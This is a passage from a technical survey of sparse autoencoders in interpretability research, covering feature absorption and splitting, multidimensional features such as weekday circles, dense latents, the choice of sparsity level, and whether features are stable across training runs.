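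One participant in the same debate accepted this account of the drawing network but argued that large language models are different. That network does the same thing on every input, while a language model has a huge number of tasks. A full product code would give every task its own attributes and allow every combination of them. For 1,000 tasks with fifty attributes each, it would need 50,000 coordinates, far more than the few thousand numbers in a typical activation vector. Most of that capacity would go to absurd combinations, such as an animal's height together with the mood of a Latin verb. Since a text usually involves about one task at a time, the network can reuse the same dimensions for different tasks. The attributes are then dense within a task but rare overall, so a sparse method could find them.

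The limited width of a dictionary also favours attributes. In this example, 65,536 latents could hold the attributes of all 1,000 tasks, but the items of only 65 tasks if each had 1,000 specific items like the animals. Switching one task from attributes to items takes 950 more latents and saves about 49 active latents each time the task occurs, so an SAE gains most by switching the most common tasks. The reply is therefore most convincing for rare tasks. For common tasks, whether the SAE learns attributes or items depends on the width and the training text, and neither is evidence of how the later layers compute.

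### Structure in the data or in the computation

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post written at Apollo Research, makes a broader objection. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical structure in one layer, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. It predicts that any method that decomposes a layer in isolation will find features of the activations.

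Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, but in the training data every pair (x, y) lies on the same complicated curve. The activations will then lie on a curve too, and a wide SAE can assign a latent to each short segment of it. These latents describe the data accurately but don't correspond to anything the network computes.

Conversely, a direction can matter to the network's computation without standing out in the activations. The post's example is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that approximates x². The output weights read a single direction in the ten-dimensional space, but nothing in PCA or an SAE favors that direction.

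A simpler version without biases shows how the sparsity criterion fails. If neuron i computes ReLU(aᵢx), the activation vector is x times one fixed direction when x is positive, and |x| times another when x is negative. The sparsest coordinates are the positive and negative parts of x, only one of which is active at a time. But the target x² is the same for x and −x, so if the inputs are symmetric around zero, the best output weights give both parts equal weight and produce a multiple of |x|. Since |x| is nonzero on every input except zero, the sparsity criterion rejects it, even though it is the only variable the network uses.

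In the comments below the post, a reader noted that gradients reveal the direction in the x² example. The output is a weighted sum of the ten activations, so its derivative with respect to them is the list of output weights, whatever the input. The authors agreed that gradients carry information that the activations lack. They expect the problem to be much harder in a layer that uses 40,000 neurons to compute 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. A method might then return many directions that look interpretable because each relates to some function's inputs, although the next layer uses other directions.

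The post also gives an example similar to the one with colours and shapes, in which an SAE learns "red square" although later layers read colour and shape separately. Bushnaq added that SAEs don't always learn combinations, because in some cases the separate features are sparser. But the network might use the combinations even then, so a lower l0 cost isn't evidence of which features the network uses.

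Several readers replied that researchers can test a candidate feature by changing it and watching the network's output. Changing the latents on the unused curve should have no effect, so this test would expose them. The test is less useful for choosing between similar dictionaries, since changing "red square" also affects a circuit that reads "red". One reader thought this hardly matters, because knowing that the network represents red and square is valuable in itself, and adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" gives the effect of red. Bushnaq answered that one could defend the neurons in the same way, because they too contain all the information. In his view, if finding the right combinations takes knowledge of later layers, the activations were not enough to identify the features.

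The authors suggest using several layers at once. Existing tools that do this include transcoders, which predict a block's output from its input, and crosscoders, which describe several layers with one dictionary. A reader objected that if a block merely rotates the plane containing the unused curve, the curve's segments still predict the output sparsely. The authors agreed that the standard versions have this flaw. They also suggest, more radically, splitting the weights into simple circuits and seeing which directions each circuit reads. In Bushnaq's animal example, this could recover both sets of features, because each set has its own circuits. Apollo Research was still working on such a method when the post appeared.

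### Features that need several dimensions

Models may represent some variables in more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and do the same with the months. Their interventions on such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that the models use them to add days and months.

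They call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds with one direction each might be parts that are never active together. They also measure how close a feature comes to each case, since real data rarely fit either exactly. One measure is the largest share of points that lie within a narrow band around a straight line. This is close to the l0 cost with an offset, because it is the share of inputs on which some coordinate can be almost zero.

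The weekday circle shows how sparse the coordinates of such a feature can be. Suppose the seven days are equally likely and evenly spaced around the origin. A coordinate in this plane is zero along one line through the origin. Since seven is odd, no two days are opposite each other, so the line contains at most one day. Each coordinate is therefore nonzero on at least 6/7 of the days, and any basis of the plane has an average of at least 12/7, or about 1.71, nonzero coordinates per day.

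Pointing the two axes at any two days achieves this minimum, so the 21 pairs of days give 21 tied bases. For example, with axes at Monday and Tuesday, Wednesday has the coordinates −1 and 1.25, and sparsity gives no reason to prefer this basis to one with axes at Friday and Sunday. Offsets allow a coordinate to be zero on two days, which lowers the minimum to 10/7, but again 21 bases reach it. Twelve months form six opposite pairs, so 15 bases tie at a minimum of 5/3.

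Sparsity can still separate the plane from other features. The product-splitting proof requires zero to be the most likely value of every linear combination in the plane. At most two days can have the same nonzero value, so this holds whenever fewer than 7/9 of the inputs mention a weekday. If weekdays are also independent of the other features, the sparsest basis isolates their plane but does not determine the axes within it.

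A wider dictionary can be sparser by giving each day its own direction, so that each day needs only one active latent. If the feature filled the whole circle, though, it would take 315 latents to describe every point to within 1% of the radius with one active latent. Two axes would reproduce every point exactly, but almost every point would need two nonzero coordinates. Engels and colleagues argued that the sparsity penalty would push an SAE towards many latents in the same plane, so they looked for clusters of similar latents to find the circles.

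*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves two results about this fragmentation. The first extends the count of latents to more dimensions. Suppose a feature fills a patch of a sphere of radius t in m dimensions, and only k latents may be active at once, with k less than m. The number of directions needed to keep the error at or below ε then grows at least as fast as (t/ε)^((m − k)/k). For a five-dimensional feature and one active latent, reducing ε by a factor of ten multiplies this bound by 10,000.

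Their second result is that l1 training can favor adding a direction to a dictionary that already spans a feature's plane. For example, a feature may fill a circle, and the dictionary may already contain two perpendicular axes of its plane. If the penalty has weight λ, the best code shrinks each coefficient by λ, so for most points between the positive axes the reconstruction falls short by λ along each axis and by √2·λ along the diagonal. Using a small amount δ of a new diagonal direction then improves the reconstruction term by about √2·λδ and adds only λδ to the penalty, which lowers the loss.

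The same holds for any other new direction in the plane, and in more dimensions, provided λ is small compared with the feature's strength. Dalili and Mahdavi also showed that an SAE with spare latents that only duplicate the axes is not at a local minimum. These results assume that every activation vector gets its best possible code. They don't cover TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latents instead of penalizing the l1 norm.

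### Ring or spokes

Splitting the weekday circle into many latents is a fault only if the points between the days mean something. Engels and colleagues found that early times of day move a weekday's representation towards the previous day and late times move it towards the next, as if the circle represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step out of the circle's plane, in the direction that separates early from late times, changed it by one to two hours.

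The researchers also tried prompts that were undecided between two days. The activations stayed near the direction of one of the two days and moved inwards, rather than around the circle towards the other day. When the two days were equally likely, the activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre. A list of seven directions, each with a variable strength, would produce the same pattern. In 32,799 excerpts of web text, the activations formed seven separate clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that the context gave to all seven days.

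One latent per day may therefore describe this feature accurately. Interventions by Engels and colleagues suggest that the circle could still matter for calculations with days, but Gupta and colleagues cite later work in which Llama solved such problems by ordinary base-10 addition. They also cite evidence that correlations in the training text can produce circular arrangements, so the circle may reflect structure in the data. However, weekdays are discrete, and they left continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

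### Sparsity by blocks

For features that span several dimensions, one can apply the sparsity criterion to blocks of directions. The criterion then penalizes the number of active blocks but not the number of nonzero coordinates within each active block.

In Dalili and Mahdavi's version, an encoder computes several coordinates for each block and keeps the blocks with the largest norms. A further penalty discourages blocks from using more dimensions than they need. They proved that if the data contain a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution assigns all of it to one block. The proof doesn't extend to several features at once.

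They trained this model on GPT-2 activations, with 4,096 blocks of six directions each and 20 active blocks per input. They compared it with three kinds of SAE that had the same total number of directions and the same number of active coordinates. The table gives the best SAE result for each measure. The concept families are sets such as weekdays, countries and animals.

| Measure on GPT-2 | Blocks | Best ordinary SAE |
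|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of a word's first letter | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption in concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in naming the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Score for written explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The last two family measures favour blocks to some extent. For absorption, a whole block counted as one unit, while each SAE latent counted separately. A classifier could use one block or up to six latents to name the family member, and six latents that each detect a single item cannot tell twelve months apart. The first-letter test scored individual coordinates for every model, so its result is better evidence. Removing the weekday block's subspace from Mistral 7B's activations also changed the model's behaviour, lowering the probability of a weekday name from 90% to 45% in places where one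 was due.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun applied the same principle to image models. They built artificial activations by adding up points from known curved shapes, and their blocks recovered the shapes much better than an SAE did. On the real models, blocks gave a shorter description of the activations and reconstructed them better. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, individual neurons and SAE latents respond to curves at particular angles, while a single block captured the full range of angles. Some of the block's coordinates repeat every 180 degrees, which explains why certain neurons respond equally to a curve and its reverse.

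They also found that, in the vision model DINOv3, blocks with room for 16 dimensions rarely used more than about four, and most of the 32,000 concepts were two- to four-dimensional. This is some evidence against one direction per feature, but some of the extra dimensions may come from unrelated features merged into one block. The sparsity criterion encourages such merging because it counts a shared block only once when two features in it are active together.

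### Features that are active on most inputs

SAEs usually contain some latents that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens (words or word fragments). Researchers call these latents dense, and some have considered them faults of training and tried to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this view on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from a layer's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, but when they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, dense latents appeared as before.

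This experiment traces the dense latents to a particular part of the activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses that part. Other tests do show this for some of the latents. One group lies in directions that hardly affect which token the model predicts. Removing some of these directions changed how uncertain the predictions were, and the effect shrank when the researchers froze the model's normalization step. So the model seems to adjust its confidence through the length of the activation vector.

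Other dense latents track the position in a sentence, paragraph or whole text, or distinguish meaningful words from function words. In one late layer, about a fifth of the dense latents promote or suppress tokens that begin with a certain letter. Another group, in the middle layers, seems to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of these latents separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Steering the model along such a pair shifted its output towards the topic the latent marked in that text. A second language model compared the output with examples and rated 53 to 80% of cases unclear when the examples came from other texts, compared with about 2 to 5% when they came from the same text. If these latents act as temporary labels, collecting the inputs that activate them will not reveal a single meaning.

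Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens belonged to such a pair. An SAE latent can't be negative, so a variable that takes both signs needs two latents, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. An interpreter who examines latents one at a time would mistake this single variable for two features.

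Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the individual variables in it. The theory gives good reason to expect this, because when sources are always on and vary continuously in strength, every basis of their subspace has the same l0 penalty.

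### What each autoencoder assumes

The design of an SAE also limits which features it can find. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder as a linear map followed by a projection. The projection replaces the map's output with the nearest list of numbers that meets a constraint. A ReLU encoder requires the numbers to be non-negative, and a TopK encoder also allows at most k of them to be nonzero.

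A latent with a ReLU, or with JumpReLU, a variant that sets values below a learned threshold to zero, is active on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. No flat boundary separates the middle one from both of the others, so no single latent can isolate it. A TopK encoder without offsets activates the same latents for all three, because which latents are largest depends only on the direction of the activation vector.

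TopK gives every input the same number of active latents, k, although some concepts need one dimension and others need many. In a test with artificial clusters of different dimensions, it reconstructed concepts with more than k dimensions poorly. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted somewhat better.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, whose encoder computes the squared distance from each activation vector to a set of learned points. It converts these distances into non-negative numbers that add up to 1, most of them exactly zero. Each latent is then active only near its point, and the number of active latents can vary between inputs. In tests on a small language model trained on formal languages and on the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE's latents matched individual concepts more closely than those of the other designs.

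SpaDE also makes assumptions. It covers a curved feature with many local latents, whereas a block-sparse method assigns the whole feature to one block. On the weekday circle, SpaDE would probably learn a latent for each day, which suits the seven separate clusters that Gupta and colleagues found. If a feature varied continuously around the circle, SpaDE would split it into arbitrary pieces.

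## What sparsity recovers when sources occur together

The proofs that sparsity identifies sources mostly assume that the sources are independent, or at least that each sometimes occurs without the others. Real sources often violate both assumptions. For example, every Python program is computer code and every Labrador is a dog, so the narrower source never occurs without the broader one. When sources are nested like this, the sparsest coordinates may not be the sources.

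### A specific source inside a general one

Suppose a general source g is on for 50% of inputs, and a specific source s is on for 20% of inputs, always together with g. Each has strength 1 when it is on. The two sources have an average of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 nonzero coordinates per input. The difference g − s is nonzero only when g occurs without s, which happens on 30% of inputs. Replacing g with g − s therefore lowers the average to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

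If a and b are the directions of the two sources, the new coordinates rebuild the activation vector as

ga + sb = (g − s)a + s(a + b).

The general coordinate keeps its direction but is now zero whenever the specific source is on. The specific coordinate compensates by adding both directions. This is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in language models in 2024. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, cites one of their examples, in which a latent for words starting with S stays off for the word "short" because a latent for "short" is active instead. Anyone who used the general latent to find words starting with S would miss "short".

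The nesting doesn't have to be strict. In general, g − s is nonzero with probability Pr(g on) + Pr(s on) − 2 Pr(both on), which is below Pr(g on) whenever g is on for more than half of the inputs where s is on. If g is on for 50% of inputs, s for 20%, and both for 15%, then g − s is nonzero on 40% of inputs, and replacing g with g − s still lowers the average number of nonzero values per input from 0.7 to 0.6.

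If the strengths instead vary continuously and without a fixed relation, g and s almost never cancel, and the gain in the nested case becomes a tie at 0.7. But most SAEs don't minimize l0 directly, and the l1 norm favours mixing. If a and b are perpendicular and the specific direction tilts by a small angle φ towards the general one, reconstructing the same activation vector requires less of the general direction, by about φ times the strength of s. The specific coefficient hardly changes, so the l1 norm falls on nearly every input that contains the specific source. Inputs with the specific source alone would counteract the tilt, but the nested case has no such inputs.

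### Common combinations

An SAE can also give a combination of sources its own latent. Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the l1 penalty encourages this, sometimes in place of latents for rarer features. Suppose there are three perpendicular features of strength 1, an SAE with three latents, and a training loss equal to the squared error plus 0.1 times the l1 norm. When features 1 and 2 occur together, two separate latents need coefficients that add up to about 2, while a latent for the combination needs only about √2. With the best coefficients, the combined latent lowers the loss by 0.056 on each such input. But using the third latent for the combination leaves none for feature 3, which raises the loss by about 0.90 whenever feature 3 occurs alone. The SAE therefore has a lower average loss without a latent for feature 3 if the combination is more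 than about 16 times as common as feature 3 alone.

A wider SAE would have room for feature 3, but Till pointed out that combinations can use up the extra latents too. If features 1 and 2 occur together in varying proportions, each proportion is a slightly different direction, and the SAE may still learn the common combinations instead of a rare feature. A weaker penalty reduces the benefit of learning combinations, but it also allows less sparse codes.

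Till used this argument to explain feature splitting, in which one latent of a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one. In the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose at width 512 split into two at width 16,384, one for complex analysis and the other for topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the network's own features might be even more specific. The splitting is also consistent with Till's explanation, in which the network may have one feature for "the" and one for each subject, and the SAE learns their combinations.

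A toy experiment shows that what an SAE learns depends heavily on the choice of data. The experiment used two pairs of features, and every input contained one feature from each pair. A small ReLU network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the features of each pair at opposite ends of an axis. SAEs trained on these activations mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, which represent combinations of one feature from each pair.

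In the first dataset, the two active features always had the same strength A. Commenters pointed out that every activation vector then lies on a diagonal, so its coefficients have an l1 norm of 2A in the basis of axes but only √2·A in the basis of diagonals. The experimenters had generated the data from the axes, which they called the true basis, but nothing in the activations favoured it, and one experimenter agreed that the SAEs were right to find the diagonals.

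This defence is less convincing for the second dataset, in which the two strengths varied independently. Unlike the first dataset, this one contains information about the original basis, because only the axes give independent coordinates. But the activations fill a square, as in Bénichou and Saito's example, so the l1 norm again favours the diagonals, and the SAEs learned them.

In a third test, 75% of inputs contained a single feature. The axes then had the lower average l1 norm, 0.63 against 0.77, and would keep this advantage as long as more than about 22% of inputs contained a single feature. But the SAEs found the axes only some of the time, probably because of a problem with the training rather than the criterion. One commenter had already noticed that many SAEs in the first test failed to minimize their own training loss.

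### What an optimal dictionary cannot contain

These examples compare particular dictionaries, but Dorrell derived a condition that every optimal dictionary must meet, whatever process produced the data. A dictionary is optimal here if it minimizes the usual l1 training loss, with non-negative latents, directions of length 1 and a constant offset. The theory leaves out the encoder and assumes that every input gets its best code.

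The case of two latents shows where the condition comes from. Let z₁ and z₂ be their activities, and let w₁ and w₂ be their directions, at an angle θ. For any small ε,

z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ = (z₁ − εz₂)w₁ + z₂(w₂ + εw₁),

so we can move a little of w₁ into the second direction without changing the reconstruction. This lowers the average activity of latent 1 by ε times the average of z₂. But the second direction now has a length of about 1 + ε cos θ, and shrinking it back to length 1 raises z₂ by the same factor. The net saving is ε(1 − cos θ) times the average of z₂.

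The difficulty is that z₁ − εz₂ is negative when latent 1 is off and latent 2 is on. Adding a constant to latent 1 on every input avoids this, and the offset can cancel that constant in the reconstruction. The constant has to be ε times the largest value of z₂ among inputs where latent 1 is off. If this is less than the saving, the dictionary was not optimal. Moving w₁ the other way gives a similar bound on the smallest value, so an optimal dictionary must satisfy

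(smallest z₂ while latent 1 is off) ≤ (1 − cos θ) × (average z₂) ≤ (largest z₂ while latent 1 is off).

With more latents, the condition compares one latent with all the others at once. If we divide each latent's activity by its average, every input on which latent 1 is off becomes a point with one coordinate for each other latent. The point whose coordinates are the values of 1 − cos θ for those other latents must lie in the convex hull of these input points, the smallest convex shape that contains them.

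Sparse independent sources easily meet the two-latent condition, because while one is off, the other is sometimes off too and sometimes far above its average. Two latents that are never off together fail the condition if their directions are too similar, because the smallest value is then too high. More generally, the latents can have any directions if each can be off without restricting the range of the others, which is a variant of range independence.

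An optimal dictionary cannot contain a general latent and a specific latent nested inside it if the two have different directions. The specific latent is on only when the general one is, so its smallest and largest values are both zero on inputs where the general one is off. Then 1 − cos θ must be zero, which means the two directions are the same. This result holds for any strengths, including the continuous ones for which the l0 costs tie.

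Splitting and absorption both solve the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces "dog" with one latent per breed. Absorption keeps a latent that looks like "dog" but is active only for dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. Dorrell proves that perpendicular latents for mutually exclusive categories meet the condition as long as some inputs belong to none of them. The latents can point in any direction if, for each category, the other categories together cover at most half the inputs.

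Leaving the specific feature out of the dictionary doesn't solve the problem either. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the best direction for "dog" includes some of the labrador direction, even if the network stores the two at right angles.

So the lack of a clean general latent in an SAE is weak evidence about the network, because the training objective would rule out such a latent even if the network represented the general and specific levels separately.

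### What happens as the dictionary grows

Splitting continues as the dictionary gets wider, because one latent pointing at an input always needs less activity than several latents with different directions. The l1 norm therefore leads to the same extreme as the l0 cost, in which each input activates one latent. Inputs share a latent if they lie on the same ray from the offset, and inputs close enough to the offset need no latent.

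This argument applies to independent sources too. If two sources have different directions and are ever active together, their combinations eventually get their own latents. Dependence probably affects which combinations get latents first, because adding a latent for a common combination reduces the sparsity penalty most. The latents of a sufficiently wide SAE trained this way become a list of the directions in which activation vectors occur.

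Some datasets reach this limit with few latents. With nearly perfect reconstruction, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. For points along the four arms of a cross, this is the centre. In Dorrell's simulation of that case, only 4 of 30 latents were ever active. If a single variable takes its minimum value more than half the time, its median is that minimum, and one latent is enough. Otherwise, values fall on both sides of the median, and two latents with opposite directions describe them. The opposite pairs of dense latents that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 fit this pattern.

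### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2's residual stream. On web text like its training data, none of the 14 million ordered pairs of sufficiently active latents violated it. Larger sets of up to 100 latents also passed, though that search covered only 25 of the latents most likely to fail.

Passing is weak evidence, since a single token on which the specific latent fires without the general one can be enough to pass. To check that failure was possible, Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers. There were no violations at layers 7 and 9, 22 at layer 6, and 146 at layer 4. Nearly all of the violations at layer 6 involved the same general latent. Layer 10 had only three violations, although the SAE reconstructed that layer worst. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of how badly an SAE fits.

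Violating pairs appeared in French and German Wikipedia and in computer code, but not in English Wikipedia. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text, it fired so often that a latent for words like "as" and "like" fired only alongside it. On the SAE's training data, such grammar latents fire almost entirely without it. Whether one latent fires only when another does therefore depends on the text, and so does which dictionary is best.

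### Choosing the number of active latents

Many SAEs fix the average number of active latents, usually called L0, instead of using an l1 penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied what happens when L0 doesn't match the data. Most of its experiments used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so L0 can be a non-integer value such as 1.8.

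Their smallest test had five perpendicular features, each on for 40% of inputs, so an average of two were on at once. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE started at the correct dictionary, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the feature they were correlated with. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the components became negative too.

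This is probably because each active latent has to partly compensate for features that the SAE had to leave out. The squared error is lowest if the latent's direction includes the amount of the missing feature expected when the latent is active, minus the average amount, which the offset already supplies. That difference is positive for features that occur together more often than chance and negative for those that occur together less often, as most pairs of topics do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

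They then used 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, all of them were mixtures of features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE that used the true directions had 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at the same L0, but when that L0 is below the true number of active features, this comparison favours an SAE with incorrect latents over one with the true directions.

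Nobody knows the true number of active features in real networks, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a way to choose L0 without it. They projected a batch of activation vectors onto every dictionary direction and sorted the projections from largest to smallest. A direction that represents one feature should have a projection near zero on most inputs, whereas a mixture of features responds to many. They therefore preferred the L0 that gave the lowest value around the middle of the sorted list. In the test with 50 features, this L0 was 11.

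Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the method to SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In layer 5 of Gemma, the value was high for small L0, dropped sharply until about 200, and then stayed nearly flat. Its lowest point was somewhere in the flat region, so they relied on the bend near 200. SAEs with about this L0 also did best on more than 100 tasks that used a few latents to predict a labelled property of the text. The Llama results were similar, with a clearer minimum. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they concluded that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

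The agreement with the prediction tasks supports an L0 near 200 for these SAEs, but it doesn't show that about 200 features are active. The method was tested on perpendicular features, and a network whose true directions overlap would have larger projections even with a perfect dictionary. There may also be no single right L0. In layer 12 of Gemma, raising L0 from 200 to 750 seemed to make some latents purer and others more mixed.

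### Dependence across time

The right number may also change within a text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that describing activations in two language models took more dimensions at later positions. They also found that the directions of up to 100 preceding tokens' activations could account for up to about 80% of the variance in the current token's activation.

They argue that SAEs make the opposite assumption. The sparsity penalty is summed over tokens, so if we interpret it as a prior, it treats the codes of different tokens as independent draws from the same distribution. If the context adds more features than the sparsity budget allows, even nearby activation vectors can have different sets of active latents.

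Dependence between tokens cannot by itself make the sparsest dictionary wrong, because the l0 and l1 penalties are averages over inputs and shuffling the tokens leaves them unchanged. Context can cause problems by activating several sources on the same token. The topic, the speaker and the current scene of a story stay active for long stretches, so they are often active together and may exceed the budget.

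Lubana and colleagues propose a method that predicts part of each activation vector from earlier tokens, without requiring a sparse code, and describes the rest with a few latents. On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predicted part had a similarity of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the slowly changing component of the activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs. In stories, the predicted part was similar for tokens from the same event and different across events.

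Some of this advantage comes from the predicted part's access to earlier tokens, since an ordinary SAE processes each token separately. The method also avoids the problem of dense features by dropping the sparsity criterion for the part where they occur, so it doesn't identify which directions in that part correspond to individual sources.

### How well the proposed repairs work

Till proposed adding a penalty on the cosines between dictionary directions. The penalty suits the nested example, where the true directions are perpendicular and the absorbed ones have a cosine of 0.71. A commenter tried a version of it on a one-layer language model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active latents. So the penalty did little harm to reconstruction, but this doesn't show that the latents were any better. Similar penalties didn't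 help in the toy experiment with two pairs of features, and were unlikely to, because the diagonals are just as perpendicular as the axes.

Matryoshka SAEs, introduced by Bussmann and colleagues in 2025, use nested dictionaries instead. Training requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, and requires the same of each larger set that includes them. If the smallest dictionary has room for "dog" but not for the breeds, its "dog" latent has to be active for every dog, so it can't develop gaps.

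Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, compared this design with others on artificial data with known features. The data had 11 general concepts, three of which each had three specific concepts under them. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption: the directions of specific concepts shifted towards that of their general concept. The Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels separate, but the directions of specific concepts under the same general concept became negatively related.

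Dorrell's result on missing features suggests why. A small dictionary with a latent for "dog" but none for the breeds does best if the "dog" direction includes a little of every breed. When the larger dictionary adds a latent for labradors, that latent has to subtract the other breeds. Chanin and colleagues found the same kind of mixing in SAEs that are too narrow, and the smallest nested dictionary is a very narrow SAE.

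Costa and colleagues' own method replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time. It finds the direction on which the activation vector has the largest projection, subtracts that projection, and repeats the search on what is left. After "dog" has been subtracted, a breed that was hard to see in the original vector can stand out. On the artificial data, this was the only method that recovered both the levels and the relations within them, as long as concepts at the same level didn't overlap too much. With more overlap, it did worse on both.

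The test suited the method because its general and specific directions were perpendicular by design. The procedure also doesn't prevent absorption. If the dictionary contains the direction a + b from the nested example, matching pursuit will select it first and rebuild the vector in one step instead of two.

On four vision models, the matching-pursuit SAE also reconstructed activations better than the alternatives at the same number of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments show that an SAE can do this even when its features are wrong. There is more direct evidence from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. Most latents of ordinary SAEs responded almost only to images or almost only to text, while matching pursuit found many that responded to both. Costa and colleagues don't claim that their SAE is better in general, and they expect it to be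 less suitable for concepts without a hierarchy.

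## Whether sparse methods find stable features in trained networks

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check an SAE against, but researchers can check whether two SAEs trained on the same activations find the same features. If the data and the sparsity criterion determine the features, and training finds the best solution, the random weights an SAE starts from shouldn't matter. Researchers can also compare trained SAEs with partly random ones to see whether the usual scores depend on what an SAE has learned.

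### How often two runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

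With 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. With 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. More than half of the latents therefore depended on the starting weights in both models. Chance would still produce far less agreement, since even the closest of 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given direction.

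Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would have none however many runs were added. The most frequently active latents tended to appear in every run and the rarest in only one. Many unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted with 86.5% accuracy when the latent was active. The other SAE in that comparison had no similar latent.

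Agreement fell as the SAEs became wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs trained with an l1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared. The effects of width and the number of active latents fit the uniqueness theorems, whose conditions are harder to meet with more directions or denser codes. But width may also reduce agreement because a wider SAE has more rare latents, each of which gets less training.

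Agreement between SAEs keeps growing with more training data even after reconstruction has almost stopped improving. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. Under the same matching rule, a BatchTopK SAE shared 2% of its features with the reference at 5 million vectors and 29% at 50 million, while a ReLU SAE shared 28% and 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million vectors.

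These figures may overstate how well independent runs would agree, because the two SAEs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (latent 2782 matches latent 2782, for instance). With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights.

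Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found more stability. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. For PCA directions, the shared portion was mostly zero and never above 15%.

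They explain this with a theorem, which assumes that activation vectors are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions and that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. Under these assumptions, a dictionary too small to hold all the directions still approximately recovers the most common ones, provided the number of active latents is set appropriately. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's results, because small SAEs mostly contain common features, and the unstable latents are largely rare ones that wide SAEs add.

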